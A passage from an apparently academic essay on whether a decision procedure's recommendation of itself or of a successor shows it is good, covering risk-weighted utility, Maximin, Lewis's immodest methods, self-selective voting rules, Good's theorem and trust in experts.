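These two agents differ only in how likely they think the bet is to win, but the advice can also reverse when that probability stays the same. In both the random-payoff example and the 30% bet, the probability is 0.3 and *k* is 2, yet the agent prefers to be less cautious in the first and more cautious in the second. Pettigrew reports a similar reversal in the 2023 draft. For several ways of spreading probability over the possible prices, an agent with *k* = 2 ranks *k* = 2.1 above her own value. With a differently shaped risk function, one that shrinks small probabilities and enlarges large ones, his agents prefer to move toward expected utility theory even when the bet has only a 20% chance of winning. The direction of the advice therefore depends on the agent's probabilities, the shape of her risk function, and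 the decisions she expects.

A successor may also recommend switching back. Suppose that an investor with *k* = 2 expects bets with an 80% chance of winning and adopts *k* ≈ 1.54. The market then changes, and she expects bets with a 30% chance. Her new procedure assigns −0.0047 to its own policy and −0.0006 to that of *k* = 2, so if those are her only options, it recommends returning to *k* = 2. This is like changing to winter tyres in November and back in April. The two changes don't imply that winter tyres are both better and worse than summer tyres, only that each kind is better for certain roads.

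The last procedure in a chain of recommendations need not be the best, because two chains with the same starting point can end at rival theories, neither of which recommends a further change. When bets have an 80% chance of winning, a chain that starts at *k* ≈ 1.54 approaches expected utility theory. When they have a 30% chance, the procedure that *k* ≈ 1.54 ranks highest is *k* ≈ 2.7, whose user would rather never bet. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is least bad, also requires never betting.

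The chain also creates a practical difficulty. One of two worries about self-undermining theories listed in Pettigrew's handout is that they leave a person unsure whether to do what the theory demands or what a strategy it endorsed would demand. Suppose the bet has an 80% chance of winning and is offered at 0.68. The agent with *k* = 2 would refuse it, but her preferred successor would buy. At 0.74, that successor would refuse, but *its* preferred successor would buy. A rule to always do what the recommended procedure would do doesn't settle which of these to follow, because it doesn't specify how many recommendations to follow first.

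### The regress of deciding how to decide

Even a single recommendation raises a similar question. The clerk used rough guessing to decide whether to keep guessing prices, but she could have first asked whether guessing was a good way to decide that. She would then have needed a method for answering that question, and could have asked whether that method was a good one. Smith (1991), in *Deciding How to Decide*, asked whether there is a regress problem here. Lin (2014), in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, observes that people do stop at some point in daily life, and takes the problem to be explaining what would make stopping rational.

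An obvious answer is that the clerk should stop when more thought isn't worth the time. If the calculator costs $10, an evening spent studying how to choose one is a waste. But her estimate of what more thought is worth is another guess, and she could wonder how much care to take over it.

Economists run into this regress when they model people who can't work everything out. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, gives an example. A man can take $100, or he can take a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. He has all the information he needs, but he can't see what follows from it. Economists might suppose that he chooses the best method of finding out, given the resources each one takes. But if he can't identify the better prize, he may not be able to identify the best method either. He might buy a book of algorithms or learn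 a programming language to help him choose a method, but he may not know which of those is best.

Lipman puts all of these possibilities into one list. The first version contains the two prizes. The next adds every way of reducing the man's uncertainty about the prizes, the one after that adds every way of reducing his uncertainty about *those* options, and so on. Lipman proves that if this process continues for long enough, it reaches a list to which another step adds nothing. Going through every finite stage may not be enough, so the proof uses sequences that continue beyond all of them. The economist uses the sequence to find a complete description of the man's options as he sees them. The man doesn't have to think through the sequence himself, and he takes whichever option seems best to him.

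This shows that we can, without contradiction, describe someone of limited ability as choosing the procedure that seems best to him. It does not guarantee that the procedure is good, because, as Lipman says, people's perceptions of their options may be "even totally inaccurate". It also relies on a single rule for choosing at every level, which is to take the option that seems best. Rhoda and Ines disagree about what that rule should be, and a complete list of ways to gather information would not settle their disagreement.

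Other philosophers discuss a regress that does concern the rules themselves. Someone who is unsure which decision theory is correct may look for a theory about how to act under that uncertainty, and then be unsure which of those is correct. Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, looks for cases in which the successive levels converge. A toy example shows how they might. One theory gives an option a value of 10 and another gives it 4. A woman who is torn between the theories considers combining their values by taking the average, which gives 7, or the lower figure, which gives 4. She is equally torn between these two methods, so she applies both to 7 and 4 and gets 5.5 and 4. Repeating the step gives 4.75 and 4. The figures converge on 4, so she doesn't need to work through the higher levels.

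But if she had used a hopeful rule, which takes the higher figure, instead of her cautious one, the same process would have converged on 10. Like a chain of successors, the process converges on a point that depends on where she began and which rules she was willing to consider. Convergence would remove her uncertainty about what to do without giving her new evidence about the option's value.

Tarsney defends a different way out in *Metanormative Regress*. He argues that the regress forces us to accept that at least one norm applies to everyone, whatever they believe about it. People can then follow a rule for handling uncertainty without first establishing that they ought to follow it. If he is right, a recommendation to switch procedures can be worth following even though no further procedure has approved the one that gave it. But the norm would then make the recommendation worth following.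 That norm would apply to both Rhoda and Ines, and at least one of them has a risk function that gives her the wrong advice.

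## Why recommending itself does not make a procedure good

Bad decision procedures can recommend themselves, sometimes for the same reason as good ones. Someone who keeps switching to whatever procedure her current one recommends will stop if she reaches one that recommends itself, but that procedure may not be the best one, or even a good one. This is a reason to be careful about counting a theory's endorsement of itself in its favour, even if the correct decision theory would endorse its own use, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

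### Easy ways to pass

A theory that permits every option in every decision recommends itself, because choosing a decision theory is a decision. Strict rules can recommend themselves just as easily. Suppose the hardware clerk follows the rule "price every order at $50, and never change how you price orders". If she uses this rule to decide whether to keep it, she will keep it. She could add the second clause to any pricing method, good or bad, without changing any prices, so the clause is no evidence that the prices are good.

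Requiring a rule to recommend itself by the reasoning it applies to everything else, rather than by a special clause, would still not exclude some terrible rules. One example is the rule of always choosing the option with the *lowest* expected utility. Suppose someone has a 30% chance of facing a choice between options worth 5.4 and 6, and a 70% chance of facing one between options worth 4 and 2. The strategy with the lowest expected utility makes the worse pick in each decision and scores 0.3 × 5.4 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.02. She would make the same picks by applying the rule to each decision as it came up, so the rule recommends itself. The proof that expected utility theory recommends itself also works for this rule if "highest" is replaced with "lowest" throughout.

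Expected utility theory also passes this test whatever probabilities a person uses. Verity, who gives Paolini a one-in-three chance of winning, would let only someone who uses the same probability bet on her behalf. Another woman who gave Paolini a 95% chance because of a dream would likewise want a delegate who said 95%. Each woman's way of choosing recommends itself, so they can't use the test to decide which probability to use.

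### Maximin

Pettigrew tests Maximin, which compares options only by their worst results, on someone who will choose between two unknown options, each worth between 0 and 1 in each of two states. To apply Maximin to decision theories, this person compares the worst result each theory might bring her. Both options might be worth 0 in the first state, and that state might be the actual one. She would then get 0 whichever option she chose. Every theory therefore has the same worst result, so Maximin permits her to use any of them, including Maximin itself.

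The same calculation permits her to use the rule of always taking the worse option, so Maximin's approval of itself is hardly a compliment.

Maximin would pass even if she never faced such hopeless choices. A strategy's worst result is the worst that any of its picks could bring. Maximin picks the option with the best worst case in every decision, so no other list of definite picks can have a better worst case overall.

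Maximin also has an obvious flaw. Suppose one option pays £50 if tomorrow is dry, another pays £100 if it is dry, and both pay nothing if it rains. Maximin permits the first option because the two have the same worst case. But the second *weakly dominates* the first, meaning it is at least as good in every state and better in some. Pettigrew describes a repaired version, Maximin+, that also rules out weakly dominated options.

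Maximin+ also recommends itself, for a less trivial reason. All the theories have the same worst case, so Maximin+ could rule itself out only if another theory did at least as well in every situation and better in at least one. In a decision where that theory did better, its pick would weakly dominate the Maximin+ pick, being at least as good in both states and better in one. Maximin+ never picks a weakly dominated option, so no such theory can exist.

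This argument relies only on the fact that nothing weakly dominates the options Maximin+ picks. Maximin+ therefore permits the use of any theory whose picks are also not weakly dominated. One example is a similarly repaired version of Maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible result. Offered £10 for sure or a lottery ticket that might win £1,000, a user of Maximin+ takes the £10 and a user of the repaired Maximax takes the ticket, however unlikely it is to win. Pettigrew observes that the repaired Maximax also recommends itself, so two theories with opposite attitudes to gambling can both recommend themselves.

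Passing doesn't protect the user of Maximin+ from avoidable losses either. If a bookmaker offered her the two bets on Paolini's match, she would refuse both, as the very cautious woman did, and miss a certain gain of £1.

Leniency helps a theory to pass but does not guarantee it. *Global Dominance*, a very lenient rule for people with imprecise probabilities, rules out an option only if some alternative looks better on its least favourable probability than the option does on its most favourable one. In his 2023 draft, Pettigrew considers someone who will say only that the chance of a certain state is between 10% and 90%, and who picks arbitrarily when Global Dominance permits both options. Global Dominance rules out choosing in this way, because maximising expected utility with a probability of 50% is so much better. Pettigrew finds it surprising that a lenient theory should fail and a strict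 one like expected utility theory should pass. This result counts against Global Dominance but gives little support to expected utility theory, since the rule of minimising expected utility is just as strict and also passes.

### Immodest methods

Beliefs raise the same problem. Lewis (1971), in *Immodest Inductive Methods*, defines an inductive method as a systematic way of letting evidence determine how strongly one believes things. People want an accurate method, but they can only estimate each method's accuracy, and they need a method to make the estimate. Lewis compares them to shoppers choosing among consumer magazines that each rank consumer magazines. To use the rankings, a shopper would already have to know which magazine to trust.

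Lewis calls a method *immodest* if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any rival. Suppose it has rained on eight of the last ten days, and a woman is considering two rules for forecasting tomorrow's weather. Copy sets the chance of rain at the frequency so far, which is 80%. Halfway sets it at the midpoint between that frequency and 50%, which is 65%. She measures error by squaring the difference between the forecast and the result, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0.

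If she trusts Copy, she thinks the chance of rain is 80%. Copy's expected error is then 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, and Halfway's is 0.8 × 0.35² + 0.2 × 0.65² ≈ 0.18. If she trusts Halfway, she thinks the chance is 65%, and the same calculation gives 0.25 for Copy and about 0.23 for Halfway. Both rules are immodest, so she can't use immodesty to choose between them.

The verdict changes if she measures error by the plain difference instead of its square. We can add a third rule, Round, which forecasts 100% if most days so far have been wet and 0% if most have been dry. The expected errors are now as follows.

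| Rule that makes the estimate | Error of Halfway | Error of Copy | Error of Round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway (65%) | 0.455 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Copy (80%) | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Round (100%) | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0 |

All three rules recommend Round, which makes her certain of rain after eight wet days out of ten. Round is the only rule that recommends itself, and it is perfect by its own estimate, but it is the least reasonable of the three.

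Lewis does not think immodesty is enough reason to trust a method. He borrows the example of a fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing is reliable, and sees the answer "Yes". "Immodesty is too easy to come by," he writes. But he does think it is "a necessary condition for stable trust". Someone who trusts a method that ranks another one as more accurate should follow that ranking and trust the other. If the new method also ranks a rival above itself, she should switch again.

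This is more modest than the recommendation inference. Lewis claims that she can't consistently keep trusting the first method completely, not that the second is more accurate. People also rely on many methods without trusting them completely. The clerk's rough guessing recommends the calculator over itself, but she can sensibly go back to guessing when the battery runs out.

Lewis hoped that immodesty might still help people choose among a family of methods devised by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Each method adds λ imaginary observations to the real ones, divided evenly among the possible outcomes, and uses the frequency in the combined sample as its forecast. With λ = 0, the forecast after eight wet days in ten is 80%, as with Copy. With λ = 10, the method adds five wet days and five dry ones, so the forecast is 13/20, or 65%, as with Halfway. The higher λ is, the more slowly the method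 responds to evidence.

Using one of Carnap's measures of accuracy, which averages squared errors over many possible samples, Lewis showed that exactly one method in the family is immodest on any given sample. Requiring immodesty would therefore settle which method to use, but when the sample is empty or contains only one kind of thing, the immodest method is λ = 0. After seeing a single wet day, someone who uses that method must be certain that the next day will be wet. Lewis thought this plainly unreasonable, but he kept the requirement of immodesty and suggested changing the measure of accuracy or considering more methods.

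A correction published the following year overturned the formal result. Lewis had estimated each method's accuracy partly by how it would do in circumstances that the evidence already ruled out. If we exclude those circumstances, every method in the family is immodest on any evidence. That includes the method with infinite λ, which keeps forecasting 50% however many wet days its user sees. Immodesty may still be necessary, but it eliminates none of the methods Lewis wanted to use it to choose between.

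### Disagreeing about disagreement

In *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, Elga (2010) uses the same idea to criticise *conciliatory* views of disagreement, which are popular. On these views, someone who learns that a trusted adviser with the same evidence disagrees with her should move toward the adviser's opinion.

Suppose Ana thinks the chance of rain is 80% and her colleague thinks it is 40%. If she splits the difference, she will say 60%. But her colleague also thinks that people who disagree should stick to their own opinions. If Ana compromises on that question too, she becomes much less confident that she should have moved to 60%, because the rule she now half accepts would have kept her at 80%. Her conciliatory view therefore requires her both to say 60% and to doubt the principle that led her to say it.

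Elga compares this to a magazine that tells readers to buy only toaster X, but also tells them to follow a rival magazine, which recommends only toaster Y. Nobody can follow both pieces of advice. He concludes that a purely conciliatory view is incoherent. He prefers a partly conciliatory view, on which people should move toward the views of those who disagree with them about many subjects, but not about how to handle disagreement.

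That exception may look like special pleading. Elga imagines a reader who complains that *Consumer Reports* always rates itself the best consumer magazine, and asks the editors to judge it as rigorously as they judge cars. They can reply that when they recommend a toaster, they present the recommendation as a good one. It would be inconsistent to also say that contrary recommendations are better, so they have to rank their own magazine first.

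This is a good defence of the editors, but it also means that ranking their own magazine first is no evidence that the magazine is good. Every consistent magazine that rated magazines would put itself first, whether its staff tested toasters for months or picked one at random. In the same way, the stronger the argument that a method must recommend itself, the less we learn about its quality from finding that it does.

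Elga's argument works less well against a decision theory such as CDT. The magazine's two pieces of advice conflict because they are about the same purchase. CDT's advice at 7 p.m. and its verdict at 9 p.m. are about two acts with different effects, so a person can consistently accept both.

### Voting rules that choose themselves

Groups can also use a procedure to decide whether to keep it. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) reports that 53.6% of New Zealand voters chose in a 1993 referendum to replace first-past-the-post elections with a mixed proportional system, while 67.9% of British voters chose in 2011 to keep first-past-the-post.

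Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, asks which voting rules would always choose themselves. He assumes that people care only about results, so they rank voting rules by the options those rules would select. A rule is *self-selective* in a given situation if it selects itself when the group uses it to choose from a list of rules. Voters are indifferent between rules that would produce the same result, and Koray breaks these ties in whatever way helps the rule being tested. A rule is *universally* self-selective if it selects itself in every situation against every list of rivals.

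*Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* (Koray and Slinko, 2006) gives a case in which a familiar voting rule does not select itself. Three friends are choosing among five restaurants by the Borda count, which gives four points to a voter's first choice, three to the second, and so on down to zero. Two of them rank the restaurants A, B, C, D, E, and the third ranks them E, B, C, D, A. B wins with nine points, against eight for A. The friends then use the Borda count to decide whether to keep it or let the first friend choose. She would choose A, which the first two friends prefer to B, so letting her choose wins by two votes to one.

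If the recommendation inference were sound, this vote would show that dictatorship is a better rule than the Borda count. But the second friend supports the dictator only because both happen to like the same restaurant.

Koray's theorem covers rules that are *neutral*, meaning they treat all the options alike, and *unanimous*, meaning they select any option that everyone ranks first. Such a rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter always gets her first choice. A dictatorship is self-selective because no other rule could give the dictator anything she likes better. Koray and Slinko point out that an "anti-dictatorial" rule, which always selects a particular voter's *least* favourite option, is self-selective too. No other rule gives that voter a worse result, so she can rank this one last, and it then selects itself. The theorem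 excludes it only because it isn't unanimous.

Many more rules can pass in a single situation. Koray and Slinko describe 19 voters with these preferences among four candidates.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | C | B | D |
| 4 | B | A | C | D |
| 5 | C | A | B | D |
| 6 | D | B | A | C |

Under plurality voting, D wins with the most first choices. In a runoff between the two leaders, D and C, C wins by 13 votes to 6. A wins the Borda count. B wins under the Condorcet rule, which selects the candidate who would beat each of the others in a two-way vote. Each rule elects a different candidate, so the voters rank the rules as they rank the candidates. Each rule therefore selects itself when used to choose among the four, but they can't all be the best rule for the group to use.

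Koray's universal test is hard to pass partly because it includes absurd rivals. Koray and Slinko find that some rules other than dictatorship can pass if the group first excludes inefficient rules, which sometimes select an option when everybody prefers another. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* proves that the theorem still holds when a rule faces only one rival at a time, as in most referendums. The same paper shows that majority voting can recommend itself if the voters' preferences are restricted. When there is always an option that would beat every other in a two-way vote, the Condorcet rule, which chooses that option, passes, and it is the only neutral and unanimous rule that does so while treating all voters alike.

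### Majority rules that vote themselves out

People often choose a voting rule before they know what they will vote on. *Choosing How to Choose: Self-Stable Majority Rules and Constitutions* (Barberà and Jackson, 2004) models this choice. Each voting rule in the model is a quota, the number of votes needed to change the status quo. Each voter knows only how likely she and the others are to favour a change, and she prefers the quota that gives her the best chance of getting her way. A quota of *s* is *self-stable* if, for every other quota, fewer than *s* voters prefer that quota to *s*.

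In one example, a group of ten has six reformers, each with a 99% chance of supporting any given change, and four cautious members, each with a 1% chance. The reformers most prefer a quota of 4, and the cautious members most prefer 8. We can use these figures to calculate how often each member would get her way.

| Votes needed for a change | Each reformer | Each cautious member | Average over all ten |
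|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% | 1% | 60% |
| 6 (majority rule) | 95% | 7% | 60% |
| 7 | 5% | 97% | 42% |
| 8 | 1% | 99% | 40% |

Only the quotas 7 and 8 are self-stable. Under majority rule, the six reformers have enough votes to lower the quota to 4. The four cautious members then have enough votes to raise it to 8, and the six reformers are too few to change it back. Both votes are valid under the rule in force at the time, yet the group ends up with a self-stable rule under which its members get their way far less often than under majority rule. Reformers who saw this coming might leave the quota alone. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) considers such forward-looking voters.

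Barberà and Jackson say they want to explain which constitutions last, not which are better, and their results show how different those questions are. On average, majority rule gives members their way at least as often as any other quota, whatever the members' chances of favouring change. It is also self-stable if all members are equally likely to favour change, because it is then everybody's favourite. But a divided group may use majority rule to vote for a different rule.

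Some groups have no self-stable quota. Suppose that three of five members each have a 50% chance of favouring a change, the fourth has a 37.5% chance, and the fifth has an 18.75% chance. The first three would like a quota of 2, the fourth 3, and the fifth 4. If the quota is 3, the first three can lower it to 2. If it is 2, the other two can raise it to 3. The remaining quotas are also unstable. If a voting rule had to recommend itself to be acceptable, this group could have no acceptable rule. Yet the group needs a rule, and a quota of 3, which is majority rule, still serves its members best on average.

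A group can make a rule last by making it hard to amend. Barberà and Jackson prove that majority rule is always stable if changing it requires unanimity. But in the group of ten, requiring unanimity would protect any quota from 4 to 8, because every change would displease either the reformers or the cautious members. The requirement protects a quota in the same way that the clerk's clause about never changing how she prices orders protects her pricing method.

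Barberà and Jackson consider only rules that give everyone an equal vote. Gafni drops that restriction and finds that in one setting only a dictatorship is sure to remain in place. Suppose three people are each equally likely to vote for or against any proposal. Under majority rule, each gets her way 75% of the time. Someone then proposes that a change should pass whenever either of the first two supports it. Those two would still get their way 75% of the time, while the third would drop to 50%. Since the first two would lose nothing, they might vote for the new rule, and it would then pass by two votes to one. But under that rule the first person can pass any motion by herself, including one that makes her dictator.

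A vote to change the voting rule therefore shows that enough people to win under the current rule expect to get their way more often under the new one. The new rule may be better for the whole group, or just for them. In 2000, Californians voted to reduce the majority needed to approve local school bonds from two-thirds to 55%. According to Barberà and Jackson, the measure passed with 53.4% of the vote, because a statewide proposition needed only a simple majority. The same share would not have approved a school bond under either threshold.

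### Whether self-recommendation is necessary

A procedure can recommend itself without being good, but it is harder to say whether a good procedure must recommend itself. A good voting rule need not, because a group's vote on its own voting rule combines the interests of people who want different things, and the result may not be anyone's considered opinion about which rule is best. For example, the five people without a self-stable quota have done nothing wrong by using majority rule.

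A procedure can also be useful without recommending itself. Guessing is a good way to price a small order even if it recommends using a calculator, and nearly any procedure will recommend another if a sponsor or a predictor rewards people for switching.

The best case for requiring a procedure to recommend itself concerns theories that claim to be completely correct. The argument from correctness supports this requirement for decision theories, though a defender of risk-weighted expected utility can still reject it. Lewis's argument about trust supports a similar requirement for methods of forming beliefs. This second requirement is harder to object to, because a person can't fully accept one forecast while thinking that a different one is more accurate.

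Even where a correct theory must recommend itself, the fact that a theory does so is weaker evidence that it is correct if many incorrect theories do too. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain theory is correct, and is sure that a correct theory would recommend itself. If half of all incorrect theories also did, learning that this one recommends itself would raise her confidence to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or about 33%. If 95% of them did, her confidence would rise only to about 21%.

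## When a recommendation is evidence that the successor is better

It is weak evidence for a procedure that it recommends itself, since so many bad ones do. A recommendation to use a different procedure can be better evidence. When the clerk's rough guess favours a calculator, she has some reason to think that a calculator would price orders better, though the recommendation inference treats that reason as proof. A more defensible version of the inference claims less:

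1. A is usually right about which of two procedures makes better choices in a certain kind of situation.
2. A recommends B because, by A's reckoning, B makes better choices than A in situations of that kind.
3. So B probably makes better choices than A in those situations.

People rely on arguments like this whenever they trust what a mechanic says about a gearbox. The argument doesn't assume that a procedure must be better if it is right to adopt it, because line 2 is already about the choices B makes. But line 2 is false of many recommendations. Line 1 can also be false even if A makes good everyday choices, because judging procedures is a separate skill.

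### Reasons for recommending a switch

Suppose an antiques dealer prices her stock by eye, and this method recommends four different changes to her on four different occasions.

On one occasion, her decision procedure recommends paying for a database of auction results. Her prices are off by $80 on average, and the database would reduce that to $30. She would keep this advantage even if she moved to another town or none of her customers knew how she set her prices.

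In another case, a seller's decision procedure recommends that she never lower a marked price. A table is worth $400 to her, and buyers would pay up to $600 for it. While buyers know that she will accept anything over $400, they offer $450. Once they know that she never lowers her prices, they pay the marked price of $550. The rule makes her $100 better off because it changes what buyers do. At a fair in a distant city, where nobody knew about the rule, following it would mean turning down offers of $450 and taking the table home.

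Her insurer then offers to cut her premium by $2,000 a year if she uses its valuation software. The software is less accurate than she is, and its mistakes would cost her an extra $500 a year. She should still use it, because she would be $1,500 a year better off.

Finally, suppose she shares Rhoda's attitude to risk and leaves an assistant instructions about which investments to choose. Like Rhoda, she might want to cancel those instructions when the offer arrives, even though she has learned nothing new about the investments.

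We can tell these cases apart by asking whether B would still choose better than A if the options and the facts that determine their outcomes stayed the same. The database would, but the fixed-price rule would not, because when a buyer is about to leave and his last offer is $450, refusing it costs the dealer $50. The software would choose worse. In the last case, the answer depends on when she asks, so the recommendation can't show that either way of choosing is better. Only the database is a better way of pricing antiques, although the dealer also had good reason to adopt the rule and the software.

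Defenders of Gauthier or FDT may object that people are readable and constantly judge how others will behave, so a procedure that does well among them is better in the world we live in. This is an advantage, and anyone designing an agent should take it into account. But it depends on who is judging the agent and how they react, and it could become a disadvantage among others who react differently.

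Accuracy has limits too. The database is no use for a piece unlike anything sold at auction, and some sellers may refuse to deal with a woman they know is so well informed. If they refuse, she loses business because of their reaction, though her valuations are as good as before. So accuracy carries over to new circumstances better than influence over other people does, but not to all of them.

A recommendation often rests on several reasons. A hospital may adopt a protocol both to reduce mistakes and to protect doctors from lawsuits. Someone who hears only that the hospital switched can't tell how much each reason contributed, and the protocol might even lead to more mistakes.

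### Free information

The clearest case of a switch that improves accuracy is finding something out before deciding. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. By this theorem, someone who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before she chooses, and expects to do better if the evidence might change her choice.

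Good was answering an old puzzle, which the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson had discussed in 1931. A card drawn from an ordinary pack has a 3 in 13 chance of being a jack, queen or king. But suppose the card has a mark on its back, and only one in five of the marked cards is a jack, queen or king. The puzzle is why the second figure is a better guide, when each is correct given the information behind it. Hosiasson argued that people can expect to gain more from their decisions when they use more information. Torsell finds the same idea in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.

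The patient from Pettigrew's example shows how the theorem works. The first medicine is worth 9 or 3 to her, depending on which illness she has, and the second is worth 0 or 10. If she has to choose now, she takes the second medicine. A free test that is always right would let her match the medicine to the illness.

| Procedure | First illness (40%) | Second illness (60%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
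| Choose now | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Test first | 9 | 10 | 9.6 |

The procedure "choose now" recommends "test first" when applied to the question of how to choose. Here the recommendation inference has true premises and a true conclusion. Testing first is also at least as good as choosing now, whichever illness the patient has, so even someone who thinks her 40% is far too high should agree that she ought to take the test.

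The test doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it is right 80% of the time, whichever illness she has. The table below splits each medicine's expected utility by test result.

| Medicine | Test says first illness | Test says second illness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.24 | 2.16 | 5.4 |
| Second | 1.2 | 4.8 | 6 |

If she chooses now, she has to pick a whole row, and the better one is worth 6. If she tests first, she can pick the larger figure in each column, which gives 3.24 + 4.8 = 8.04. Good's proof generalises this. Picking the best entry in every column can't give a smaller total than picking the best row, because she can always pick the same row in every column. The two totals are equal only when one row is best in every column. That would happen if the test were right only 52% of the time, since she would then take the second medicine whatever the result.

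The theorem holds only if the evidence is free, or at least costs less than it is worth, which is 3.6 for the perfect test. The person must also maximise expected utility. Rhoda doesn't, and she may turn down free information. Finally, looking must neither change the facts nor be evidence about them. This last condition fails in some versions of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor also foresees whether the agent will look inside the opaque box before choosing. An EDT agent who has seen what is inside will take both boxes, so if she looks, the predictor has probably left the opaque box empty. She would therefore rather not look.

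The theorem also doesn't show which standard of rightness is correct. Under both "choose now" and "test first", the patient aims for the medicine with the highest expected utility. The two procedures differ only in how much she knows when she picks one, so she can accept the recommendation to test first without doubting that standard. The recommendation to replace CDT with another decision theory is different, because the theories differ in what they recommend even when their users have the same information.

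### How much to trust the adviser

Even when A recommends B for the right kind of reason, A may be wrong. Suppose that when A compares two procedures, it picks the better one 80% of the time. Someone who thought B had a 50% chance of being better than A should raise that to 80% when she learns that A recommends B. If she had given B only a 20% chance, the recommendation should raise it to 50%.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that A's standard is itself faulty, and that its recommendations are then no better than a coin toss. A picks the better procedure with a probability of

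0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65.

The recommendation now raises her confidence to 65% if she started at 50%, or to about 32% if she started at 20%. This is some evidence, but much less than the adviser's good record suggested. Someone who only suspects that a theory is false can still learn something from its advice, though Kagan argued that a false theory's advice is no support for its successor.

A faulty standard may be worse than a coin toss for choosing a successor. Suppose the antiques dealer unknowingly undervalues pottery by 30%, and she tests two valuation programs by comparing their estimates with her own. For a vase worth $100, her estimate is $70, and the programs' estimates are $72 and $98. By her figures, the first program is off by $2 and the second by $28, so she buys the first, which shares her bias, even though the second is much closer to the true value.

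Random mistakes would do less harm. If her estimates for such vases were $30 too high as often as $30 too low, the program that gave $98 would usually score better over many vases. Its average squared error by her estimates would be 904, against 1,684 for the program that gave $72. A rough but unbiased method can therefore be a good way to judge more precise ones, which is why the clerk's guesses could lead her to a good calculator. A biased method tends to favour successors with the same bias. If A's standard is biased in this way and picks the better procedure only 30% of the time, the 65% figure falls to 55%.

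FDT's defenders would describe CDT as biased in this way. They think CDT mistakenly ignores the link between a person's choice and an earlier prediction of that choice, and that son-of-CDT inherits this mistake. If they are right, CDT's recommendation is least reliable in exactly the cases where son-of-CDT and FDT disagree. Even if they are wrong and the recommendation is sound, it supports son-of-CDT rather than FDT.

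The dealer can discover her bias by checking what her pottery sells for. It is harder to find a comparable test for a standard of rational choice, because one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what their earnings show.

The more A's recommendation of B discredits A, the weaker a reason it is to adopt B. A critic who uses the recommendation as proof that A is flawed therefore needs some other reason to prefer B. Suppose that learning that A advises against its own use raises her confidence that A's standard is faulty from 50% to 90%. If a sound standard picks the better procedure 80% of the time and a faulty one is no better than a coin toss, the chance that A has picked the better procedure is now 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 53%.

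### Trusting a successor with every decision

A recommendation may cover a single decision, a certain mix of decisions, or every decision in some field. The more it covers, the more it implies about B. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) study the broadest kind. On their account, a person defers to an expert if, for any decision she might face, she would rather have the expert's opinions determine the choice than her own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney.

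They show that this preference is equivalent to a condition on her beliefs called *total trust*. She totally trusts an expert if, for any quantity and any number, learning that the expert's estimate was at least that number would make her own estimate at least that high. The quantity might be tomorrow's rainfall or the profit on an investment. Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as her own on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

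Someone can trust an expert in a weaker sense and still not want the expert to decide for her. Dorst and colleagues found an example by computer, which we retell here with an investor and her adviser. She thinks a company has a 17% chance of being sold, a 56% chance of carrying on as it is, and a 27% chance of failing. She isn't sure what her adviser thinks, but whenever she learns that his confidence in any claim is at least a certain level, hers becomes at least that high too. The same holds for his confidence in one claim on the supposition that another is true. An investment in the company gains 29 if it is sold, loses 3 if it carries on and loses 13 if it fails, so by her probabilities she expects to lose 0.26 by investing. She knows in advance that her adviser has one of three sets of opinions and would invest on any of them, so she learns nothing from finding out that he would invest.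 She still expects a loss, so she would not let him make this decision.

The clerk doesn't totally trust the calculator either. She prefers it for her usual mix of orders, but for simple orders alone she would rather guess, because guessing is quicker. But the patient totally trusts her future self after a free test, at least about which illness she has. By Good's theorem, she would want that better-informed self to choose between *any* two medicines, however good or bad each would be for each illness.

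Total trust also excludes some of the misleading reasons for a recommendation. In the model that Dorst and colleagues use, the value of a choice depends only on which option the expert picks and what the facts are. An insurer's discount for using certain software therefore doesn't affect that value, and neither do customers' reactions to how a dealer sets her prices. If A's user totally trusts B, she expects B's opinions to lead to better choices.

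Most experts deserve this kind of trust only about certain subjects. The online post *local trust* gives the example of Alice, a weather forecaster who is always 0%, 25%, 75% or 100% confident of rain. Someone who relies on her thinks there is a 40% chance of rain tomorrow. If he learned that Alice was at least 75% confident, he would raise his estimate to 75%. But if he learned that she was exactly 75% confident, he would raise it only to 70%, because he thinks she is a little overconfident.

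He should still let her bet for him if he would otherwise have to decide without hearing her forecast. Suppose a bet wins £28 if it rains and loses £72 if it doesn't, so it is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 72%. On his own, he would refuse it. Suppose also that on days when Alice is at least 75% confident of rain, she says 75% five times out of six and 100% otherwise, and that it always rains when she says 100%. She takes the bet on all of these days. By his reckoning, it loses £2 on average when she says 75% and wins £28 when she says 100%, so letting her decide gains him an average of £3. But if he could hear her forecast and then decide for himself, he would bet only when she said 100%, and would gain an average of about £4.67.

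A person can treat a procedure's advice in the same way. Even if she would rather follow A's recommendation than choose without it, she may do better by asking how A reached it and correcting for mistakes she knows A makes. She also needs to ask which subjects she trusts A about, because a method may deserve complete trust about prices but very little about methods of pricing.

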